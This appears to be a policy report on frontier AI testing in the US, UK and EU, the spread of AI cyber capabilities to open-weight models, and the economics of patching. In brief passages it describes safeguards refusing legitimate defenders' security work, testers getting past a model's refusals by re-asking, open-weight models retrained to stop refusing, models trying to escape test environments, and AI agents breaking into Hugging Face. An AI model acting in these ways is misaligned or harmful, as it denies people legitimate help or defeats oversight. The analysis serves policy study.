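It is not clear what the companies agreed to. Nolan reports that those at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House did not announce any agreements. A month later, people familiar with the process told Axios that they still did not know how to engage the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One of them said that companies had in effect been told they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

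Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The secrecy also means that a company that was not invited has to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. Allies do not know whether they could be trusted partners (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

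The missing terms also determine what officials may do with a submitted model. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. So outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA, which has its own reasons to want a good hacking model, may use a submitted model for anything besides testing.

### CAISI and the NSA

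The order gave the NSA the most important decisions, and CAISI lost some of its independence soon afterwards. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from June 2026, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. They had also told it to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal did not name its sources. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together, but her published reply did not address the instructions.

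Later evidence supports the report. Members of Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). But the joint assessment of Kimi K3 had come out in July, so the ban was not total. Perhaps it did not apply to Chinese models, or officials made an exception for work with the British.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president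 could bring CAISI more attention and money.

The main criticism of the NSA's new role is that its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside the process can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres have secure premises and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. But the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors the centres she names, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

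The director must consult civilian officials, but this is a fairly weak defence of the arrangement because the director can ignore their advice. A stronger defence is that a designation does not compel a company to do anything, if companies really are free to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that they will be for long, because when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, people tend to judge the remaining companies by it. The firm also warns that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand models to an American intelligence agency.

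### How voluntary is it?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows what the government can do to a company without any law on AI testing. Its dispute with the government began over how the military could use Claude, not over any refusal to be tested. The company had an agreement with CAISI, and NNSA's experts had been testing its models since 2024.

On the same day in February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Defense Department said it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two lawsuits. In the first, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order. That was in March. In August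 the judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors, ruling that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. In the second, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, so the Defense Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

These results suggest that courts will let the government choose its suppliers but may stop it from punishing a company more widely. Losing government sales alone may not matter much to a large developer. Anthropic's whole defence contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.4% of one year's revenue at the rate of more than $47 billion a year that the company had reached by May. A testing requirement that applied only to government suppliers would therefore put little financial pressure on such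 a company, though it could matter more to a smaller one.

Export controls had a much greater effect. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched off the models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security.

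Anthropic could not offer its newest models for 18 days, until officials were satisfied, which is much like needing a licence. The order states only that *section 3* does not authorise a licence, and the Commerce Department was using export law, so this did not contradict section 3(c). CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which was shaped by competing presidential advisers and business leaders.

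The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Transformer describes the government as delaying the model before approving it. A company in that position might submit its models more readily than one would expect under a purely voluntary scheme. It might also be less frank about what those models can do, because it has seen the government take a rival's product off the market with no published standard for allowing it back.

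### The White House Accord

AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page document commits them to monitoring their models during training and use, in addition to the internal teams, outside audits and board committees mentioned earlier. None of these controls gives the government access to a model for testing.

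The Accord's signatories also overlap only partly with the five developers that have agreements with CAISI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, whose parent company SpaceX signed the Accord, are in both groups. Microsoft, the fifth developer, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five.

CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December administration officials and the six companies agreed on some dates for the Accord, which had come without a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place. Its board committee "will aim" to meet by the same date.

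These milestones are easy to check but do not guarantee much. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Missing the deadline would not break any law, although the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if the company had misled the public about what it was doing. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law "over time".

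On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Its leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. None comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, and Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA has no role either. CAISI and CISA, the offices with the most experience of testing models and helping civilian organisations defend themselves, may therefore have less influence on the report than intelligence and defence officials.

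### Britain and the European Union

The British system is as voluntary as the American one but seems to achieve more. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, especially if they were classified. Still, AISI has more money and staff, and developers have a practical reason to cooperate with testers who find flaws the developers missed.

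AISI also has better connections in its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became its interim director in 2025. If AISI finds something alarming, it can quickly reach people with the power to warn hospitals or protect government networks. But it cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Most leading developers are American, so AISI could lose access if the US government told them to stop sharing their models.

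The European Union's AI Act legally requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act also covers open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It usually begins by asking for documents. If the documents do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide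 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $47 billion, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Act does not make government testing routine. The Commission may never evaluate a model whose paperwork looks adequate, whereas AISI may test the same model thoroughly because the developer invited it to. The Commission also has no signals intelligence agency or nuclear weapons laboratory, since national security remains the responsibility of member states. It may be less likely than AISI to discover a serious risk, although it has more power to act on one.

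The European Commission also had to wait more than five years after proposing the AI Act in April 2021 before it could enforce these rules. By contrast, the United States signed its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI within about a month of Mythos Preview's release.

### Should the United States make testing compulsory?

The argument for making government tests mandatory is that the people who would suffer from a dangerous model, such as hospital patients, have no say in its release. A government test can reveal dangers that the developer missed or played down, but a developer that can decline the test may do so when the result is most likely to be inconvenient.

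The five developers with CAISI agreements all signed voluntarily, and none is publicly known to have refused a test. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. Private testers already face limits because they depend on developers' invitations. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it to, and that nondisclosure agreements restrict what its researchers can discuss.

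The third step depends on having capable testers. A legal duty to submit models to an office as small and short of leadership as CAISI might add paperwork but little useful testing. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, addressed this problem in a letter to the administration on 13 October. They asked that CAISI lead the development of measurable safety standards and that CAISI and NIST hire more experts. They also want CAISI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy to become federal testing sites for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models' attempts to escape their test environments. Under their proposal, universities and qualified companies could also test models, which would reduce developers' control over who examines their models.

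Opponents worry most about delays and government power. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees even the current framework as a "de facto licensing regime" that officials devised behind closed doors. A government with formal power to block releases could use it against a company it disliked, as the Anthropic case shows. A mandate would also do little about models that foreign developers publish online without seeking American approval.

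The worry about power is a good argument against a licence that officials can grant or withhold as they please, but a weaker one against a legal duty to submit to testing, because the lack of such a duty did not protect Anthropic in June. A law could protect companies better than the present system if it required officials to publish their criteria, set them a deadline and let the developer release the model once the deadline passed. Officials who wanted a longer delay would have to convince a court. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

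A duty of this kind would give up some safety for speed and fairness. If testers ran out of time before they found a dangerous ability, the developer could release the model anyway. Requiring a licence before release would avoid that mistake, but it would delay every model, including those that defenders need. The better choice depends on how good the tests are. Current tests are so uncertain that a licensing office would often have to approve or refuse a model on little more than a guess.

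Congress had several proposals before it in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led system and, according to Crowell & Moring, includes internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. A House bill on AI and civil rights would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. The FRONTIER Act was still under consideration in late October. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

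## Why safeguards on one company's model are not enough

Suppose an AI company releases a model that can break into most hospital networks, but its safeguards are perfect, so no user ever gets it to help with an attack and no thief ever copies its parameters. How safe is a hospital a year later if it has changed nothing about its computers?

The hospital is probably in more danger than before. By the summer, several other companies have models that are just as good at breaking into networks, and one of them is open-weight. A criminal gang downloads it, retrains it to stop refusing and uses it to attack the hospital. The first company's safeguards still work, but they have no effect on a gang that uses a different model. The company may know about the flaw the gang exploits, but it has no right to change the hospital's servers. In March, the first company's model had refused to help the hospital's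 own technician look for weaknesses in the network, because her request looked just like an attacker's.

The story depends on four premises. First, comparable capabilities reach other developers, open-weight models or thieves. Second, a safeguard binds only the users of the model that has it. Third, the system under attack belongs to someone else, who has to make or accept any change to it. Fourth, safeguards that block attackers also block some defenders. If capabilities spread without the safeguards, the danger remains even if one model's safeguard is perfect, and the people who can then reduce it are mostly those who make or run the target. Stricter safeguards would not solve this problem and would block more technicians. Safeguards still matter because they help determine how long the hospital has to prepare.

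### How quickly capabilities spread

Rival companies often catch up first. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 and got similar scores on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. A rival can also train its model on another model's answers, without stealing any parameters, a technique called *distillation*.

Researchers have better measurements for open-weight models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. It compared them using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted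 an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

The true gap may be even larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

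The gap also grows by a day every day until a new open-weight release shortens it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

These figures describe general ability. For cyber, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

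AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It did not adapt its methods to open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026, and AISI warned that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made.

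Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by the research firm Lyptus.

It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI found that the gap in cyber had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly, from three months to four. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. If both trends continued from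 Mozilla's estimated gap of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends measured over short periods often don't last, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy for open models. Still, a hospital planning for 2027 should not count on open models being more than a few months behind.

An attacker may not have to wait for an open-weight model that equals the best closed one. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" about three months after Mythos Preview first did, although NIST placed Kimi K3 well below the leading models. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts, but that may be enough for a gang that can keep trying. Moonshot soon published the model's weights.

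GPT-6 Astra, which solved AISI's Zero Energy network, came out on 3 September 2026. If the same lag of 4 to 7 months holds, a comparable open-weight model would come out roughly between early January and early April 2027.

### What safeguards cannot reach

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer ban or monitor people who run their own copies, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without retraining the model.

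An AI company also usually cannot secure the systems that attackers target. After GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's network, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also told them to disconnect systems that do not need internet access, test their backups and take old systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. OpenAI cannot take these steps for a hospital. A software maker can sometimes install patches automatically if the owner has agreed. Google, which makes the Gemini models and the Chrome browser, can therefore protect Chrome's users directly, but few AI companies also make the software that attackers target.

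Safeguards also make some defensive work harder. Finding a flaw to fix it starts with the same steps as finding one to exploit it, so a filter often cannot distinguish the two from the request alone. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that this affects their security company, Hacktron. They can plan around a model that openly refuses security work, but they find hidden restrictions worse because a model's performance may drop without users knowing why. That was one reason they tested open-weight models on flaws that the maintainers of a small web application had already fixed. The best closed models were still ahead, but only narrowly.

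A developer can reduce this problem by checking who its customers are and giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but many defenders will be left out. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that the evaluation company Vals compared models on hacking tasks in simulated company networks. OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81% of the tasks, averaged over two tests. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. A small hospital that is not a trusted partner may therefore have to defend itself with a public model that refuses to help, while its attackers use an open-weight model that is nearly as good as Daybreak at these tasks.

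### What a head start is worth

A *head start* is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' access to a comparable one. It can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models if defenders get a model before its public release. It can be shorter if defenders take two months to approve a new tool, or if attackers get round a closed model's safeguards and do not have to wait for an open-weight one.

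Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software. A patch is ready on the first day of the head start, and owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days. The share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/60), or 71% after 30 days and 25% after 120 days. The table shows how a longer head start or faster patching changes this share.

| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Exposed after a 30-day head start | After 120 days | After 210 days |
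|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 84% | 50% | 30% |
| 60 days | 71% | 25% | 9% |
| 30 days | 50% | 6% | 1% |

Doubling the head start has the same effect as halving the time it takes to patch half the systems. AI companies and governments can lengthen the head start by guarding models and delaying releases, but faster patching depends mostly on the people who make and run the software. If they patch nothing, every system will still be exposed when the head start ends, however long it lasts.

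A small percentage can still mean many computers. If all five million internet addresses found running PHP in October had needed the patch, 25% would have been 1.25 million and 9% would have been 450,000.

The calculation is also optimistic. If finding the flaw and writing the patch take up the first 60 days of a 120-day head start, half the systems are still exposed at the end, instead of a quarter. Some systems also have no one maintaining them. If nobody ever patches 10% of all systems, 32.5% are exposed after 120 days, and the share never falls below 10%. For those unpatched systems, a longer head start helps only if someone uses it to take them offline.

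Patches can also help attackers. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can read the fix doesn't have to discover the flaw, so a weaker model may be enough. In such cases defenders have much less time than the lag between models suggests.

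### Adaptation

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) provide a general theory of such preparations in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In their account, developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Safeguards and limits on release act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the rest.

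Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance would include police work that deters gangs from attacking the hospital. Defence would mean patching its servers so that an attack fails. Remedy would include backups and a plan for sending patients elsewhere, so that patients do not die if an attack succeeds. They recommend repeatedly assessing risks, developing responses and putting them into practice. Government testing contributes mainly to the assessment.

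*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a complement to restricting AI, because restrictions become harder to maintain as more developers can build advanced models, and they also block beneficial uses. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, went further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first company to reach a capability may have to spend heavily, but the cost of matching it falls as chips and algorithms improve. Preventing its spread would therefore mean controlling more and more people and computers. Toner would rather use the *adaptation buffer*, the period between a leading developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available.

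Defenders may get to use only part of that buffer. If a company keeps a new model to itself for three months and an open-weight model matches it after four, defenders get a head start of only one month from the four-month buffer.

Adaptation also has to be possible in the time available. Four months may be enough to patch a browser, but not to replace every old scanner in a country's hospitals. Where adaptation takes years, even a brief restriction on a capability may be worth serious drawbacks.

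*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives adaptation a smaller role. The paper concerns AI about as capable as skilled people. Its main strategy against misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, through safeguards, monitoring and security. It also includes "societal readiness", such as using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. The emphasis on restricting access makes sense in a technical paper by a developer, which controls its own models, but it leaves open who would install the patches and pay for them.

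### Could governments stop the spread instead?

Some experts would rather stop dangerous models from spreading. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies handle risk, as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". If every developer followed this advice, defenders would have a much longer head start.

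Moonshot tried a milder approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It cut hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By the company's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the final model solved 81% of the problems in a difficult cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, so it kept about nine-tenths of its measured ability. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* notes that the model was only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. Mythos 5 had come out in June, about five months before Moonshot published the weights.

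Leaving dangerous text out of training data may work better for biology than for hacking, which probably depends more on the general programming skill that developers want their models to have. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of models' training data. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining to restore that knowledge, although they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt.

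A ban on open-weight releases would also have to include China to make much difference. On 3 December, according to Raschka, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States had banned open-weight releases by its own companies, the overall gap that day would have been the same. Chinese companies have little reason to stop releasing open-weight models, which are one of their main ways of competing with American companies.

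Governments might have more success with the computers that run the models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running the model has at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent access from a hosting company, which could check its customers and watch for attacks much as developers of closed models do. Moonshot's licence already requires a company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro to sign a separate agreement if it earns more than $20 million a year. That agreement could include safety checks. However, a well-funded gang could still rent chips and run the model itself, and a poorer one could use a smaller model.

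### Do open models help defenders more?

Restricting open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Papadatos thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

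Open models do give defenders some benefits that attackers do not need. A bank can run one on its own computers without showing its confidential code to an AI company, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without warning. In the Vals tests, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with one of OpenAI's models, so using DeepSeek lets a defender check many more systems on a fixed budget, but also lets a criminal attack many more.

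The balance between attackers and defenders seems to depend on what holds a defender back. A cheap tool for finding flaws greatly helps a software company that can test and deliver a patch within days, but does little for a hospital that already has a long list of known flaws and nobody to fix them. Hugging Face employs many AI engineers, so its experience is about the most favourable case Delangue could have chosen. An open-weight release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so defenders are better off if they have already had several months with a closed model of the same strength.

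### Making developers pay, or letting them do the repairs

Another proposal is to make AI developers liable for the damage their models help cause. Liability could discourage reckless releases and so lengthen the head start. But in the hospital example, the developer with perfect safeguards did nothing wrong, so the hospital would have to sue the developer of the open-weight model. That developer might be in another country or unable to pay. The hospital would also have to prove which model the gang used, which would be hard because a gang that runs a model on its own machines leaves few records.

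Lawmakers can instead place liability on companies able to fix the flaw. New European Union rules treat software as a product and can make its manufacturer liable for failing to supply necessary security updates. They cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. They exempt free software developed outside a commercial activity, which probably includes PHP.

AI companies could also offer to do the repairs themselves. This is already useful when they have permission, and some companies send software makers suggested patches along with reports of flaws. Repairing someone's computer without permission is usually a crime, because American and British law prohibit unauthorised access even when the intruder means well. Governments have occasionally made exceptions. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI delete malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of private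 email servers. The FBI did not patch the flaw that had let the hackers in, so the owners still had to.

Giving an AI company a general right to repair other people's systems would be dangerous, even if the company were competent. A change that works on one network may shut down a machine on another, and the company would not know which machines keep patients alive. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers who had agreed to receive its updates automatically. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Hospitals are therefore sensible to test a patch before installing it, even though each day of testing shortens their head start.

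## Why defenders act too little and too late when each decides alone

A head start helps little if defenders do not use it, and many do not fix even the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. In 2025 these organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. AI probably did not cause the decline, because the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

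Some of these organisations were probably careless, but others may have had good reasons to wait. In a *coordination problem*, each party makes a sensible choice alone, but all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen together. Telling defenders to try harder does not solve such a problem, because each is already doing what is best for itself given what the others do.

### Five obstacles

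Sometimes the benefits of protection go to others. The economist Hal Varian observed in 2000 that a computer owner might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own disk, but not to stop it from using her machine to attack a company such as Microsoft. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* compares insecure computers to air pollution, because their owners do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause.

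A group may also be only as safe as its weakest member. Anderson and Moore give the example of a besieged medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. Unlike Varian's computer owner, a family that neglects its stretch endangers itself, but even a family that guards its stretch well is in danger if its neighbours neglect theirs.

Other kinds of protection can survive one holdout, unlike a city wall with a gap in it, but they work only once enough people have them. Everyone therefore waits for others to pay for them first. DNSSEC, for example, adds digital signatures to the internet's address book, so that criminals cannot secretly redirect visitors to a fake website. A website gains little from signing its entry until the services that look up addresses check signatures, and those services gain little from checking until many websites sign.

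Warnings can help attackers as well as defenders. GLM-5.3, for example, turned Firefox's public fixes into exploits. But if a software maker keeps quiet to avoid this, its customers do not know they need to act.

Finally, some defenders are willing to act but lack the money or skill. The volunteers behind cURL, a free tool for transferring data, closed their programme for reporting flaws because of a backlog, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. If every other organisation promised to act, websites that were waiting to adopt DNSSEC could go ahead, but cURL's volunteers would not have more time, so theirs is not strictly a coordination problem. A joint decision would help them only if it came with money or staff.

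Verizon's figures suggest that lack of means is a large part of the problem. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites data from Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's study. The number of cases in which an exploited flaw was found on a system rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. By Qualys's measure, teams fixed the cases they got to as quickly as before, but got to a smaller share. If Verizon's percentages apply to the same cases, organisations fixed about 137 million in 2025, up from 112 million the year before, but the number left unfixed also rose.

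### When one defender is enough and when all must act

Economists call something a *public good* if people benefit from it whether or not they contribute to it. People who benefit without contributing are *free riders*. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in ways other than the addition that traditional theory assumed. Suppose three organisations spend 2, 5 and 8 hours on a shared defence. In a *total-effort* case, the quality of the defence depends on the sum of their work, 15 hours. In a *weakest-link* case it depends only on the smallest contribution, 2 hours, and in a *best-shot* case only on the largest, 8 hours.

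Hirshleifer concluded that groups come closest to providing enough of a public good in weakest-link cases and fall furthest short in best-shot cases. A member of a weakest-link group who does less than the others lowers protection for everyone, including herself, so she cannot free-ride on their work. In a best-shot group one good effort is enough, so everyone can hope someone else will make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory and found this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). They also noted that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

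Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the theory to computer systems. In its model, each operator compares the cost of extra effort with the resulting increase in the chance that the system works, multiplied by the value it places on a working system. As an invented example, suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and *x* units of effective effort give the system a 1 − e^(−*x*) chance of working. An operator that values a working system at *v* then has reason to add effort until the chance of failure falls to 1/*v*.

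| Value of a working system to each of two operators | How efforts combine | Chance it works if each decides alone | Chance under the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Total effort | 90% | 95% |
| 10 and 10 | Weakest link | 90% | 90% |
| 10 and 4 | Total effort | 90% | 93% |
| 10 and 4 | Weakest link | 75% | 86% |

The weakest-link rows show what happens if the operators reach the best of several stable outcomes. Another stable outcome is that both do nothing, since one operator's effort is wasted if the other makes none.

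Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links holds here when the two operators are alike. When they differ, the one that cares less sets the level of effort for both. The joint plan would leave that operator slightly worse off (by about 0.13) and the other better off (by about 0.51), so the operator that cares more might have to pay the other to cooperate. Varian also showed that, when operators' costs differ, adding operators tends to make total-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable.

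Finding a particular software flaw is close to a best-shot task, because once Calif and Wiz had found the PHP flaws, nobody else needed to find them. Removing all the flaws from a program is closer to a total-effort task, because different testers find different flaws.

Patching can be a weakest-link task if an attacker who breaks into one system can reach all the others. Suppose 20 operators share such a network and each has a 95% chance of patching in time. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 patch in time is about 36% (0.95²⁰). For that probability to reach 90%, each operator would need about a 99.5% chance of patching in time.

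Some organisations, such as two unrelated websites that run PHP, do little harm to each other by patching slowly. If attackers pick the easiest victim, as in the "weakest target" game of *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, better protection for one organisation may send them to another. Each organisation then has a strong reason to be better protected than the others, rather than to free ride on their protection.

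### Two connected firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) showed that two firms can get stuck without protection even when both know all the risks. Its main example was an airline that can screen the bags it checks in but not those transferred from another airline. The same model can describe two firms with connected computers.

Suppose an unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a breach through its own systems, and a breach costs 100. Protection costs 15 and removes that risk. But if the neighbouring firm is unprotected, there is also a 0.5 chance of a breach through the neighbour, which the firm's own protection does not stop. A second breach adds no further damage.

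- If both firms protect themselves, each pays 15.
- If neither does, each expects to lose 60. Of this, 20 comes from its own weakness (0.2 × 100) and 40 from its neighbour's (0.8 × 0.5 × 100, where 0.8 is the chance that it has not already suffered a breach).
- If only one does, its expected cost is 65, made up of 15 for protection and 50 (0.5 × 100) for attacks through its neighbour. The unprotected firm expects to lose 20.

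Both joint outcomes are stable, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. If both are protected, a firm that drops its protection saves 15 but expects to lose 20. If neither is protected, a firm that buys protection raises its expected cost from 60 to 65. With the same risks and prices, two firms can therefore end up paying 15 each if they trust each other, or expect to lose 60 each if they don't.

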